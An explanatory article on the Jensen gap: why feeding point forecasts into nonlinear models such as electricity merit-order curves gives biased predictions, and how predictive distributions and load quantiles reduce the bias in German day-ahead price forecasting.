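# Why putting point forecasts into a nonlinear model gives biased predictions, and how predictive distributions correct it

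## Point forecasts, nonlinear models and Jensen's inequality

A point forecast is a single number used to predict an uncertain quantity, usually the quantity's mean or median. Forecasters often put this number into a model to calculate something else, such as a price from tomorrow's electricity demand or a bill from next month's phone use. This introduces no bias if the model is linear, but the result from a nonlinear model generally differs from the average outcome, even when the input forecast is right on average and the model is exactly correct.

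Suppose a quantity X will be either 0 or 10, with equal chance, and the model is f(x) = x². The mean of X is 5, so 5 is a sound point forecast. Putting 5 into the model gives 25, but X is never 5. The model will return 0 half the time and 100 the other half, for an average of 50.

The 25 is the plug-in prediction, f(E[X]), which is the model's result when the input is set to its point forecast. E means the probability-weighted average. The 50 is the expected outcome, E[f(X)], which is the average of the model's results over all possible inputs. The Jensen gap is the expected outcome minus the plug-in prediction, here 50 − 25 = 25.

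"Biased" here means wrong on average over many forecasts. In the example, the forecast of 5 misses by 5 every time, but it is too low about half the time and too high the other half, so it is unbiased. The plug-in prediction of 25 is 25 too high about half the time and 75 too low the other half, so on average it is 25 too low. Better data on the mean of X would not remove this bias, because 5 is already the correct mean.

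Getting 50 requires a predictive distribution, which gives a probability to every possible value of the quantity, rather than the mean alone. Forecasters often provide the distribution as a list of quantiles. A quantile is the value below which the quantity falls with a stated probability, so the quantity exceeds its 0.9 quantile one time in ten, and the median is the 0.5 quantile. Weather services tend to use an ensemble, a set of forecasts of the same event that start from slightly different conditions and together serve as a sample of possible outcomes. A predictive distribution is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often events happen, so events given a 30% chance should occur about 30% of the time. If the distribution is not calibrated, the model's average output over it will generally still be wrong.

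*The role of probabilistic load and renewable prediction* (Uniejewski and Ziel, 2025) is motivated by electricity prices, which depend nonlinearly on the residual load, the demand that other power plants must cover after wind and solar generation. This relationship follows the merit-order curve, which is the market's supply curve with plants ranked from cheapest to most expensive.

### The inequality and its proof

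A function is convex where its graph curves upward, meaning that its slope rises from left to right, and concave where its graph curves downward and the slope falls. Jensen's inequality gives the direction of the error in both cases:

- if f is convex, E[f(X)] ≥ f(E[X]), so the plug-in prediction is too low or exactly right;
- if f is concave, E[f(X)] ≤ f(E[X]), so the plug-in prediction is too high or exactly right.

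The proof needs only a tangent line. Write μ for the mean of X and draw the line that touches the graph of a convex f at μ. To the right of μ the curve climbs faster than the line, because its slope keeps rising. To the left the curve's slope is smaller than the line's, so going leftward it drops by less. Either way the curve never dips below the line:

f(x) ≥ f(μ) + f′(μ)(x − μ) for every x.

When both sides are averaged over the possible values of X, the last term vanishes because the deviation X − μ averages to zero, leaving E[f(X)] ≥ f(μ). If f has a kink at μ, there is no single tangent, but the argument still holds for any line that touches the graph there and stays below it. For concave functions, the inequality is reversed, so E[f(X)] ≤ f(μ).

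The proof also shows that the gap equals the average height of the curve above its tangent at the mean. In the opening example, the tangent to x² at 5 is the line 10x − 25. The curve is 25 above this line at both x = 0 and x = 10, so the gap is 25.

Equality therefore holds exactly when the curve lies on that line at every value X can take. Either X does not vary, or f is straight across the whole range in which X varies, even if it bends sharply elsewhere. If the slope is strictly increasing everywhere, equality holds only when X does not vary. *The grand picture behind Jensen's inequality* (2022) states this in a theorem that also gives an upper bound on the gap. For a convex function on an interval from a to b, the gap is at most the greatest vertical distance between the curve and the chord joining its endpoints. It reaches that distance only when all the probability sits at the two ends,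 in the right proportions. For x² between 0 and 10 the bound is 25, so the opening example has the largest possible gap for that range.

Maligranda (1998), in *Why Hölder's Inequality Should Be Called Rogers' Inequality*, traces Jensen's inequality to an 1889 paper in which Otto Hölder used Taylor's formula to prove it for functions whose second derivative is never negative. Johan Jensen found it independently, under a much weaker assumption. Jensen (1906), in *Sur les fonctions convexes et les inégalités entre les valeurs moyennes*, calls a function convex if its value at the midpoint of any two points is at most the average of its values at those points. He extended the inequality from two points to four, then eight, then any number, and finally to arbitrary weights for continuous functions, following the steps of Cauchy's proof that a geometric mean never exceeds an arithmetic one. According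 to Maligranda, Jensen added a note at the end conceding that the formula was less new than he had believed, because Hölder had already proved it under a stronger assumption.

### How large the gap is

Knowing the sign is of limited use if the gap might be a rounding error. A rough size comes from Taylor's formula, which approximates a smooth function near μ by a parabola:

f(X) ≈ f(μ) + f′(μ)(X − μ) + ½ f″(μ)(X − μ)².

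Take averages. The middle term vanishes as before, and the average of (X − μ)² is the variance σ², the square of the standard deviation σ. This leaves

gap ≈ ½ f″(μ) σ².

In the formula, the gap is proportional to the curvature at the mean, f″(μ), and to the square of the input's spread, so doubling the spread quadruples the gap. For f(x) = x², the second derivative is 2 everywhere, so the formula is exact and the gap equals the variance. If X in the opening example is instead −5 or 15, the mean is still 5 and the plug-in prediction is still 25, but the expected outcome rises to (25 + 225)/2 = 125 and the gap grows from 25 to 100. A steep slope makes the output uncertain but does not by itself bias the prediction, because f′(μ) does not appear in the formula.

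Biologists use the same formula. Denny (2019), in *Performance in a variable world*, considers a hypothetical animal whose metabolic rate rises with body temperature, peaks and then falls, a curve that is concave over most of its range. At a constant 26°C the rate is 4.8 watts per kilogram. If the temperature alternates between 21°C and 31°C, the average temperature is still 26°C but the average rate is lower, and swings of ten degrees either way lower it further. Tropical land species tolerate only a narrow band of temperatures, so their performance curves bend sharply, and Denny notes that fluctuations affect them more than species with broad, gentle curves.

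The formula treats the curve as a parabola, and it is good only as far as the parabola is. Take f(x) = eˣ and let X follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0. The exact gap is then e^(σ²/2) − 1, and the formula gives σ²/2:

| Standard deviation of X | Exact gap | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |
| 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.649 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 6.39 | 2.00 |

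When the spread of X is half a unit, the approximation underestimates the gap by about 6%. When the spread is two units, it gives less than a third of the gap. The approximation is poor when the curvature changes much across the range that X plausibly covers, because the curvature at the mean then poorly represents the curvature elsewhere.

### Bounds on the gap

A forecaster who distrusts the approximation can ask for limits instead. Liao and Berg (2017), in *Sharpening Jensen's Inequality*, supply a pair that need nothing beyond the mean, the variance and the range of X. They start from the height of the curve above its tangent and divide it by the squared distance from the mean:

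h(x; μ) = [f(x) − f(μ) − f′(μ)(x − μ)] / (x − μ)².

By construction the gap is exactly the average of h(X; μ)(X − μ)². Replace h by its smallest value over the range of X, written J₋(μ), and the result cannot be too large. Replace it by its largest, J₊(μ), and the result cannot be too small. Hence

J₋(μ) Var(X) ≤ gap ≤ J₊(μ) Var(X).

The bounds replace ½ f″(μ) in the second-order formula with the lowest and highest values of h. For a parabola, h is constant, so the two bounds coincide and the answer is exact. The extremes of h are often easy to find. If the slope f′ is convex, as for eˣ, h increases from left to right, so its lowest value is at the left end of the range and its highest is at the right end. If f′ is concave, as for −log x, h decreases and these positions are reversed.

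Liao and Berg test the bounds on 100 random numbers between 10 and 100, with f(x) = −log x. The gap is then the logarithm of the ratio of the arithmetic mean (54.830) to the geometric mean (47.509). The true ratio is 1.154, and the bounds on it are 1.075 and 1.331. Cruder bounds, which use the extremes of ½ f″ instead of those of h, are 1.034 and 21.7.

The bounds can also be uninformative. For eˣ with an input that can take any real value, h ranges from 0 to infinity, so the theorem bounds the gap only between 0 and infinity, which adds nothing to Jensen's inequality. Liao and Berg partly fix this by splitting the real line into three intervals of equal probability and bounding the gap piece by piece. For a standard normal input (mean 0, standard deviation 1), this raises the lower bound from 0 to 0.409, against a true gap of 0.649, but the upper bound remains infinite.

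Gao, Sitharam and Roitberg (2017), in *Bounds on the Jensen gap, and implications for mean-concentrated distributions*, explain that when f grows faster than x² far from the mean, the variance alone is not enough to limit the gap, because two inputs with the same variance can differ enormously in how often they take values far from the mean. Their upper bound uses higher moments, which are averages of |X − μ| raised to larger powers. It is finite for x⁴, where Liao and Berg's upper bound is infinite, but it still excludes exponentials. *Tight Bounds for Jensen's Gap with Applications to Variational Inference* (2025) also goes beyond the variance, extending Taylor's expansion to higher orders to account for features of the input such as skew.

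### Where the approximation fails

Kinks are the most common problem in practical models, because so many prices and payments have thresholds. For example, f(x) = max(0, x) is flat up to zero and then rises with slope 1. Its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink, where it does not exist. Suppose X is normal with standard deviation σ and a mean a little below zero. The second-derivative formula then gives a gap of zero. But the expected outcome is positive, because X is sometimes above zero, while the plug-in prediction is zero. The true gap is about 0.08σ when the mean is one standard deviation below the kink, and about 0.40σ when the mean is at the kink.

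That last figure grows with σ, not σ². Gao and colleagues show that, in general, how fast the gap shrinks as the input becomes more certain depends on how close the function is to a straight line near the mean. If the function has a second derivative, the gap shrinks at least as fast as the variance, so halving the spread cuts a small gap to about a quarter. At a kink, halving the spread only halves the gap, so better input forecasts reduce it more slowly there.

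Jumps in the model make the problem worse. Suppose a model returns 1 if X exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. The expected outcome is then the probability of exceeding the threshold, but the plug-in prediction can only be 0 or 1. If X is normal with a mean half a standard deviation below the threshold, the plug-in prediction is 0 and the expected outcome is 0.31. If the mean equals the threshold, the two differ by 0.5 however small the standard deviation is. A function with such a jump is also neither convex nor concave over its whole range, so Jensen's inequality cannot give the direction of the error.

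Jensen's inequality also doesn't give the direction of the gap between the mean output and the output at the mean input when a smooth curve bends both ways. The gap can even be zero. Gao and colleagues use the example of a sine function with an input distributed symmetrically around zero, where the downward bend on one side offsets the upward bend on the other. Moving the mean slightly to one side would produce a gap again.

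Heavy tails, meaning a substantial chance of values far from the mean, can make the formula inaccurate even for smooth functions. Let X follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, in which larger values are rarer but never impossible, and let f(x) = e^(tx). With t = ½, a case Liao and Berg work through, the true gap is 0.351, while the second-order formula gives 0.206. With t = 0.9, the true gap is 7.5 and the formula gives 1.0. At t = 1, the expected outcome is infinite because f grows as fast as large inputs become rare, yet the formula gives 1.4. No information about the curve near the mean can reveal this problem. Averaging the model's results over the predictive distribution itself, for instance over many random draws from it, avoids the formula's error, though in the infinite case there is no finite average to find.

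### Mean, median and the choice of error measure

The results so far apply to the mean of the outcome, but not to its median. An increasing function f, however curved, maps the median m of the input X to the median of the outcome, because f(X) is below f(m) exactly when X is below m. The same is true of every other quantile. A decreasing function also maps quantiles to quantiles but reverses their order, so the 0.9 quantile of the input becomes the 0.1 quantile of the outcome.

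A plug-in prediction can therefore match the median of the outcome but miss its mean. Let X be 0, 5 or 10 with equal probability, and let f(x) = x² again. The mean and median of X are both 5, so the plug-in prediction is 25. The possible outcomes are 0, 25 and 100, so the median outcome is also 25, but the mean is 41.7, which is 16.7 higher than the prediction.

Plugging the median of X into a function is only guaranteed to give the median of the output if the function is monotonic. Squaring is not monotonic, because x and −x have the same square. If X is normal with mean 0 and variance σ², the plug-in prediction for X² is 0, while the mean of X² is σ² and its median is about 0.455σ².

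The right summary depends on the use. A company that pays the outcome every day for a year needs the mean, because the mean determines the expected total. Someone who wants a figure that the outcome is equally likely to exceed or fall below needs the median. In practice, people often make this choice unintentionally when they pick an error measure to score the forecasts. The two usual measures are the mean absolute error (MAE), which is the average size of the errors, and the root mean square error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared error.

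The mean minimises RMSE. For a forecast c of an outcome Y, the average squared error E[(c − Y)²] changes with c at the rate 2c − 2E[Y], which is zero when c equals the mean. The median minimises MAE. Raising the forecast by a small step brings it closer to every outcome above it and moves it the same distance further from every outcome below it. The average absolute error therefore falls as long as more than half of the probability lies above the forecast, and it stops falling at the median.

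Score the two candidate predictions from the three-value example both ways:

| Prediction | RMSE | MAE |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in prediction, 25 | 45.6 | 33.3 |
| Expected outcome, 41.7 | 42.5 | 38.9 |

Predicting the expected outcome gives a lower RMSE than the plug-in prediction but a higher MAE. A correction that removes the bias entirely can therefore increase the MAE, and a tester who looked only at MAE would reject it.

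Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, shows that an error measure can rank an uninformed forecaster above an informed one. He simulated a volatile asset whose daily value is the square of a normal variable, and scored 100,000 forecasts from each of several forecasters. A "statistician" who knew the process reported the true mean every day, while a "pessimist" who knew nothing about it always reported 0.05. The statistician had the lower mean squared error (5.07 against 7.61), but the pessimist had the slightly lower mean absolute error (0.96 against 0.97). This happened because absolute error rewards forecasts of the median, and the statistician had reported the mean. Another forecaster, who used the same knowledge to report the median, had a mean absolute error of 0.86.

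Gneiting recommends telling forecasters in advance either how their forecasts will be scored or which summary to report. Modellers also need to know which summary they are using as an input. A published figure labelled only "forecast" may be a mean or a median, and these can differ greatly for a skewed quantity. Using the median of such a quantity will bias the result even if the model is linear.

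## Electricity prices read off a supply curve

In a wholesale electricity auction, each producer offers an amount of electricity and the lowest price it will accept. The market operator stacks these offers from cheapest to most expensive to form the merit-order curve. The last plant needed to meet demand, called the marginal plant, sets the price that every accepted seller receives. In Britain in 2021, gas plants set the price in 98% of hours while producing just over 40% of the electricity, according to figures cited in *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts* (Agrawal and O'Sullivan, 2026).

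Wind and solar farms cost almost nothing to run, so they enter at the bottom of the stack. *Decarbonising price formation* (2026) describes how they displace more expensive plants. Modellers often leave wind and solar out of the stack and read the price off at the residual load, so adding one gigawatt (GW) of wind has the same effect on the price as cutting demand by one GW.

The supply curve steepens when few plants are left idle, because those are the most expensive to run. Even among plants burning the same fuel, old ones need more of it per unit of electricity. *Electricity Price Modeling and Asset Valuation* (Carmona, Coulon and Schwarz, 2012) shows the steepening in PJM, a market in the north-eastern United States, where offer prices in early 2003 climbed sharply as the total quantity offered approached the market's capacity of about 70 GW. Stored electricity does little to soften the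 effect because storage is expensive, so the price depends mostly on supply and demand at that moment. *Have wind and solar energy increased electricity price volatility?* (Hirth, 2026) puts the cost of battery cells at about $60 per kilowatt-hour of storage, against about $0.20 for natural gas storage.

### A plug-in price of 92 and an expected price of 122

Uniejewski and Ziel illustrate the Jensen gap with a merit-order curve and a distribution of residual load centred on 30 GW. The price at 30 GW is 92 euros per megawatt-hour (EUR/MWh), but the average price over the distribution is 122.44 EUR/MWh, a third higher. They drew the curve as an example rather than estimating it from bids, so the difference of 30 euros is not a measurement of the German market.

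A simple formula gives nearly the same numbers. Let the price at a residual load of x GW be

P(x) = 92·exp(0.25(x − 30)),

so that each extra gigawatt raises the price by 28%. Let the residual load be normally distributed with a mean of 30 GW and a standard deviation σ of 3 GW. One standard deviation below the mean, at 27 GW, the price is 43 EUR/MWh. One standard deviation above, at 33 GW, it is 195. The average of these two prices is already 119.

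For the exact answer, write the load as 30 + σz, where z is a standard normal variable. The expected price is then 92 times the average of exp(0.25σz). The normal density contains the factor exp(−z²/2), and completing the square gives

0.25σz − z²/2 = −(z − 0.25σ)²/2 + 0.25²σ²/2.

The first term on the right describes the same bell curve moved sideways, and its total probability is still 1. The second term does not depend on z. The expected price is therefore

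92·exp(0.25²σ²/2),

which is 121.9 EUR/MWh when σ is 3 GW.

The median price is still 92 EUR/MWh, because the curve always rises. The price exceeds 121.9 only about 35% of the time, but sometimes by a lot. At 36 GW the price is 412, 320 above the plug-in price, while at 24 GW it is 21, only 71 below.

If the exponent's slope is 0.1 instead of 0.25, each gigawatt raises the price by about 10.5% and the expected price is only 96.2 EUR/MWh. The table gives the expected price for several slopes and spreads, all with a plug-in price of 92 EUR/MWh.

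| Slope per GW | σ = 1.5 GW | σ = 3 GW | σ = 6 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 92.3 | 93.0 | 96.2 |
| 0.10 | 93.0 | 96.2 | 110.1 |
| 0.25 | 98.7 | 121.9 | 283.4 |

The ratio of the expected price to the plug-in price depends on slope and spread only through their product. A slope of 0.05 with a spread of 6 GW gives the same expected price, 96.2, as a slope of 0.1 with a spread of 3 GW. When the product is 0.15, the expected price is about 1% above the plug-in price, and few users would notice. When the product is 0.75, the expected price is 32% above the plug-in price, and when it is 1.5, the expected price is three times the plug-in price. The second-order formula from the previous section gives 117.9 instead of 121.9 when the product is 0.75, but only 195.5 instead of 283.4 when it is 1.5.

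These prices apply to someone who buys the same amount whatever the load. A retailer whose customers use more electricity when residual load is high buys more in the expensive hours. If its purchases are proportional to residual load, it pays an average of 131 EUR/MWh in the example with a slope of 0.25 and a spread of 3 GW.

The exponential curve describes the extremes poorly. It has no ceiling, whereas the German and French auction curves stop at 4,000 EUR/MWh. Applying that limit would lower the largest figure in the table from 283 to about 263 and leave the others almost unchanged. The exponential curve also cannot produce negative prices, which occur when there is more wind and solar power than the market can easily absorb. Carmona and colleagues allow for them by adding a section at the bottom of the curve where the price falls increasingly fast as the load drops. That section is concave,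 so the plug-in price is too high if the load is likely to stay within it.

### Averaging the curve over forecast errors

Instead of correcting each prediction separately, a forecaster can correct the curve once. Let F be the point forecast of residual load and ε the forecast error, so that the actual load is F + ε. If the error is independent of the forecast, the expected price given the forecast is

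P̃(F) = E[P(F + ε)].

P̃ is the original curve averaged over the error distribution, so its value at each forecast is an average of the prices at nearby loads, with more weight on more likely errors. Averaging leaves a straight line unchanged if the errors average zero. The exponential curve keeps its shape but rises by the same percentage everywhere, which is 32% for a slope of 0.25 and a spread of 3 GW.

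Real supply curves have kinks and flat stretches, and averaging changes their shape. Suppose the price rises by 10 EUR/MWh per gigawatt up to 30 GW, stays at 50 EUR/MWh from 30 to 40 GW because many similar plants offer at the same price, and then rises by 30 EUR/MWh per gigawatt. With normally distributed errors, the expected prices are:

| Forecast load | Original curve | Averaged, σ = 1 GW | Averaged, σ = 3 GW |
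|---|---|---|---|
| 27 GW | 20 | 20.0 | 17.5 |
| 30 GW | 50 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| 35 GW | 50 | 50.0 | 51.2 |
| 40 GW | 50 | 62.0 | 85.9 |
| 43 GW | 140 | 140.0 | 147.5 |

Averaging rounds off both corners, raising the price at 40 GW, where the curve bends upward, and lowering it at 30 GW, where it bends downward. With a spread of 1 GW, the middle of the flat stretch stays flat, because errors rarely reach either end. With a spread of 3 GW, the expected price climbs from 38 EUR/MWh at 30 GW to 86 EUR/MWh at 40 GW, whereas plugging any load between those two into the original curve gives 50 EUR/MWh.

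A modeller who builds the supply curve from plant costs or bids needs to average it over the predictive distribution of load. Fitting a flexible curve to past prices and past point forecasts of load already gives something close to the averaged curve, because those prices include the effects of past forecast errors, so averaging again would count the uncertainty twice.

A single averaged curve is also right only if the error distribution stays the same, and in practice it varies. Keutz (2026), in *Bidding Wind and Solar*, notes that errors in wind and solar forecasts grow in absolute terms with expected output, so the same residual load can be much more uncertain on a windy day than on a calm one. A forecaster then needs a different averaged curve for each spread of errors, or a predictive distribution for each hour. This is a reason to give price models the distribution of load, wind and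 solar output, as Uniejewski and Ziel did in an experiment on German prices.

### Price distributions from published bids

Nord Pool, the Nordic power exchange, has published its aggregate supply and demand curves since 2012, so forecasters can use real curves. *Using published bid/ask curves to error dress spot electricity price forecasts* (Steinbakk, Lenkoski and colleagues, 2018) uses them to turn a point forecast of the price into a distribution. Error dressing means adding a distribution of past errors to a point forecast. Price errors are awkward to use because they are mostly small but occasionally enormous, whereas errors in the traded volume are close to normally distributed for a given hour of the day.

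Steinbakk and colleagues therefore modelled errors in volume. For each hour's price forecast, they found the volume at which the latest published supply curve reached that price. They then drew random volume errors from a normal distribution fitted to past errors, added them to the volume, and read the resulting prices off the curve. Most Nordic power comes from flexible hydroelectric plants with low running costs, so the curve is nearly flat over most of its length and very steep at the end. Similar volume errors therefore give a narrow range of prices on the flat part and a wide range with a long upper tail near the steep part.

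They also found that volume errors were smaller when the forecast price was close to the steep part of the supply curve. They measured closeness by how much extra volume a 50-euro price increase would bring to market, and estimated a separate mean and spread for the errors in tight hours.

They tested the method on hourly prices from January 2016 to April 2017, using the continuous ranked probability score, which measures how far a predictive distribution is from what happened (lower is better). The supply-curve method scored 1.00, compared with 1.05 for adding past price errors directly to the forecast and 1.60 for adding a normal distribution of price errors. The improvement over past price errors is small, but too large to be chance. The method had a clearer advantage in predicting high prices. Prices rose above 50 euros in only 1.14% of hours, and when the predicted probability of such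 a price was more than 10%, the supply-curve probabilities were considerably better calibrated than those from the other methods.

These scores evaluate the whole distribution, so they do not show that its mean is a better price forecast than the original point forecast. The method could even introduce an upward bias. If the original forecast is already an expected price, converting it to a volume through a convex supply curve gives a volume above the mean, and adding errors that average zero then makes the average price too high. Estimating the mean of the volume errors instead of assuming it is zero, as Steinbakk and colleagues did, can offset this bias.

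### Forecasting the curves themselves

Steinbakk and colleagues usually took the previous day's curve as given. Koechlin, Bovera and Secchi (2025, revised 2026), in *Day-Ahead Electricity Price Forecasting Using Merit-Order Curves Time Series*, forecast the next day's supply and demand curves and took the price where the two cross. They summarised each curve with a few numbers measuring how strongly it shows each main pattern of variation in past curves. They forecast these numbers from their recent values, expected demand and expected wind and solar output, then rebuilt the curves.

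They compared this approach with models that forecast the price directly, over the whole of 2024. The mean absolute errors of the best model of each kind, in EUR/MWh, were:

| Market | Best model using curves | Best model using prices only |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 7.78 | 7.98 |
| France | 14.00 | 14.58 |
| Germany | 15.53 | 13.40 |

In France, forecasting the curves helped most around midday, when solar output is high and prices often fall to zero or below. For the hour from 15:00 to 16:00, it cut the mean absolute error from 16.61 to 12.14 EUR/MWh.

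Better curve forecasts sometimes gave worse price forecasts. Koechlin and colleagues also tested an older method that describes each curve by its values at a few chosen prices. In Germany, letting that method use information from all 24 hours of previous days reduced its average error for both curves but raised its price error from 16.67 to 20.39 EUR/MWh. The curve error is an average over the whole price range, while the price depends only on where the curves cross. If they cross on a steep stretch, a small error in quantity causes a large error in price.

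The crossing point of two forecast curves is still a plug-in prediction. Koechlin and colleagues forecast the quantity offered at each price. Suppose uncertain wind output shifts the whole supply curve left or right. Averaging the quantities at each price cancels the shifts and gives back the original curve with its kinks. To get the expected price, a forecaster would have to find the crossing point for each possible pair of curves and then average the prices. Koechlin and colleagues made only point forecasts and left uncertainty about the curves to future work.

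### Forward prices

A forward contract fixes a price today for electricity delivered later. *A survey of electricity spot and futures price models* (Deschatre, Féron and Gruet, 2021) gives the standard relation, in which the forward price is the expected value of the later market price, calculated with risk-adjusted probabilities. Anyone who derives forward prices from a supply curve therefore has to average prices over the curve.

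Carmona and colleagues found an exact formula for this average in a market with coal and gas plants. The offers for each fuel follow an exponential curve, s·exp(k + mx), where s is the fuel's price, x is the amount of electricity from that fuel, and k and m are constants. The merit order combines the two curves, and its shape changes as fuel prices move. Demand is normally distributed but cannot fall below zero or exceed total capacity. The forward price is a sum of terms, one for each way coal and gas can set the price, with weights that reflect how likely each case is. The terms in which one fuel sets the price contain the same correction as the 92-euro example, the factor exp(m²σ²/2), where σ is the standard deviation of demand.

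The correction is small in their numerical examples, which measure demand as a share of total capacity. With a slope of 1 and a spread of 0.2, the factor adds 2%. When coal and gas set the price together, the combined curve is half as steep, so demand uncertainty adds 0.5%. Such overlap was common in PJM, where a single technology set the price in only 16.1% of hours from 2004 to 2010.

In those shared hours, uncertainty about fuel prices has the opposite effect. The electricity price depends on a weighted geometric mean of the coal and gas prices, which is concave. Putting the two forward fuel prices into the curve therefore gives too high an electricity price, unless uncertainty about demand is large enough to outweigh this effect.

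Gianfreda, Scandolo and Bunn (2022), in *Higher Moments in the Fundamental Specification of Electricity Forward Prices*, study the forward premium, which is the forward price minus the expected market price. In the model they extend, the premium exists because producers and retailers dislike risk. It is separate from the Jensen gap, but using the plug-in price as the expected price can confuse the two. If the plug-in price is 92 euros and the expected and forward prices are both 122 euros, the forward premium is zero, but subtracting the plug-in price from the forward price gives 30 euros.

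In their model, the market price is proportional to demand raised to the power c − 1, where c describes how fast production costs rise. When c is 2, price is linear in demand, so the expected price equals the plug-in price, which is the price at mean demand. If demand is normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, the expected price is 4% above the plug-in price when c is 3 and 24% above it when c is 5.

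Earlier work approximated the premium with a Taylor expansion in the variance and skewness of the market price. Gianfreda and colleagues added a term for kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails are, and checked both versions against simulation. In one case, with c = 5, a mean price of 35 and a standard deviation of 10, the simulated premium was −0.204. The older approximation gave −0.038 and the extended one gave −0.167.

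They simulated the exact formula for the premium. They considered expanding it in the moments of demand "certainly doomed to fail" because the formula contains powers of demand that a fourth-order polynomial approximates badly away from the mean. As demand became more uncertain, the premium first fell and then rose. It also rose when the distribution of demand had a longer upper tail or heavier tails on both sides.

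### When the uncertainty is resolved

Europe's main electricity auction takes place at noon on the day before delivery. Trading then continues in the intraday market until shortly before delivery, as forecasts of wind and sunshine improve. A load that is uncertain at noon therefore affects the day-ahead price and the intraday price differently.

Keutz models this with a quadratic supply curve, ax² + bx + c, where x is the demand left after wind and solar power. If wind and solar producers offer exactly the output they expect, the day-ahead price is the plug-in price. The intraday price depends on actual output and is higher on average by the Jensen gap, aσ², where σ is the standard deviation of output.

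Producers who want to maximise expected profit would respond by offering less in the day-ahead auction. Suppose a = 0.01, b = 0.01, c = 0, total demand is 100, and wind and solar output has a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 10. Offering 40 gives a day-ahead price of 36.6, while the expected later price is 37.6. If producers offer 39.18 instead, the day-ahead price rises to 37.6, equal to the expected later price. If they also want to avoid very low profits, they offer still less, which raises the day-ahead price above the expected later price.

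The right forecast of a day-ahead price therefore depends partly on how producers bid. On the curve with prices of 92 and 122, an auction in which everyone offered their expected output would clear at 92, even though the later price would average 122. Traders could profit by buying in the auction and selling later, and if enough did, the auction price would move towards 122.

Keutz compares the model with German prices from January 2024 to August 2025. On average, day-ahead prices were about 2 EUR/MWh below intraday prices around midday and about 2 EUR/MWh above them in the morning and evening. The model reproduces this pattern if solar producers offer expected output and wind producers avoid risk. One reason to expect solar and wind producers to differ is that German grid operators sell much of the solar power and must by law keep the amounts they sell close to the amounts produced, while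 private traders sell most of the wind power.

The match is suggestive, but the model does not explain the size of the price differences, because Keutz scaled the curvature and risk aversion to obtain realistic values. The model also fails at night, when it predicts day-ahead prices slightly above intraday prices, but the observed day-ahead prices were lower.

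## A test on German electricity prices

Uniejewski and Ziel used the curve with prices of 92 and 122 euros to argue that price models need predictive distributions of load, wind and solar output as well as point forecasts. They then tested the idea on German day-ahead prices from 2015 to 2023 and published the results in *Renewable Energy* in 2026. Adding quantiles cut the RMSE of a small price model by up to 12.4% and that of a much larger one by up to 5.9%.

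It is less clear that Jensen's inequality explains the gain, because the price models in the test are linear. Their coefficients come from past prices and past forecasts, whereas a supply curve is nonlinear and comes from bids or plant costs.

### The data and the price models

The hourly data consist of day-ahead prices, the prices of coal, gas, oil and carbon permits, and the forecasts and actual values of load, wind and solar output. The forecasts come from the transmission system operators (TSOs), the companies that run the high-voltage grid.

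The small model, called Expert, predicts each hour's price as a weighted sum of 20 variables. These are the price at the same hour one, two and seven days earlier; the last, lowest and highest prices of the previous day; the point forecasts of load, solar and wind for that hour; the four fuel and carbon prices; and the day of the week. The large model has 205 variables, including all 24 hourly prices from the previous day and from a week earlier, and the load, wind and solar forecasts for every hour of the delivery day and the day before. In both models, an extra gigawatt of forecast load changes the predicted price by the same amount whether the system is using little of its generating capacity or nearly all of it.

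Uniejewski and Ziel added between 5 and 201 quantiles of load, wind, solar output or a combination such as residual load. They refitted every model each day, separately for each hour, using the previous 728 days. The test covers 2,195 days, from late December 2017 to the end of 2023.

The largest version has 808 variables but only 728 days to estimate them from, so ordinary least squares has no unique solution. Uniejewski and Ziel instead used LASSO (least absolute shrinkage and selection operator), which chooses the coefficients β that minimise

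(sum of squared errors) + λ·(sum of |β|).

The second term penalizes every nonzero coefficient, so LASSO sets many coefficients to exactly zero and drops those variables. A larger λ drops more variables. To choose λ, Uniejewski and Ziel split the 728 days at random into seven groups, predicted each group from a fit to the other six, and kept the λ with the smallest error.

### Three ways of making quantiles

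The TSO data contain only point forecasts, so Uniejewski and Ziel built the quantiles from the forecast errors of the past year. They compared three methods.

Historical simulation adds past errors to the new forecast. *Enhancing Energy System Models Using Better Load Forecasts* (Möbius, Watermeyer and colleagues, 2023) reports the errors of the official German load forecast for 2016 to 2019. Load was more than 2.5 GW below the forecast in 5% of hours and more than 4.3 GW above it in another 5%. Adding these errors to a 60 GW forecast gives a 0.05 quantile of 57.5 GW and a 0.95 quantile of 64.3 GW.

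The version of conformal prediction that Uniejewski and Ziel tested ignores the sign of the errors. It finds the distance that 90% of past errors stayed within, then subtracts it from the point forecast to get the 0.05 quantile and adds it to get the 0.95 quantile. The interval is therefore always symmetric around the point forecast, even if that forecast is biased. Möbius and colleagues found that German load exceeded its forecast by 0.88 GW on average, so the load forecast was biased.

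Quantile regression fits a straight line for each quantile,

q = β₀ + β₁·(point forecast),

by minimising a lopsided error. For the 0.9 quantile, each gigawatt by which the outcome exceeds the line costs nine times as much as each gigawatt by which it falls short. The line therefore settles where about one outcome in ten lies above it. Because each quantile has its own slope, the lines can fan out. If the 0.1 quantile of wind output is 0.8 times the forecast and the 0.9 quantile is 1.2 times the forecast, the interval runs from 4 to 6 GW when the forecast is 5 GW, and from 24 to 36 GW when it is 30 GW. The other two methods give an interval of almost the same width every day.

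### The gains

The table gives the RMSE in EUR/MWh when the added variables are 201 quantiles of residual load. The second-to-last row is a control without any uncertainty.

| Added variables | Expert | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.86 | 24.17 |
| Historical simulation | 26.63 | 24.15 |
| Conformal prediction | 26.64 | 24.15 |
| Bent point forecasts (ReLU) | 25.67 | 23.93 |
| Quantile regression | 23.92 | 22.75 |

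The large model's best result is the 22.75 in the table. Expert's best result was 23.52, using separate quantiles for load and for combined wind and solar output. This made it more accurate than the large model without quantiles. Uniejewski and Ziel report Expert's improvement from 26.86 to 23.52 as 13.3% because they calculate percentages as differences in logarithms, here 100·ln(26.86/23.52). The ordinary percentage reduction is 12.4%. The MAE fell by similar proportions, from 14.63 to 13.02 for Expert and from 13.13 to 12.45 for the large model.

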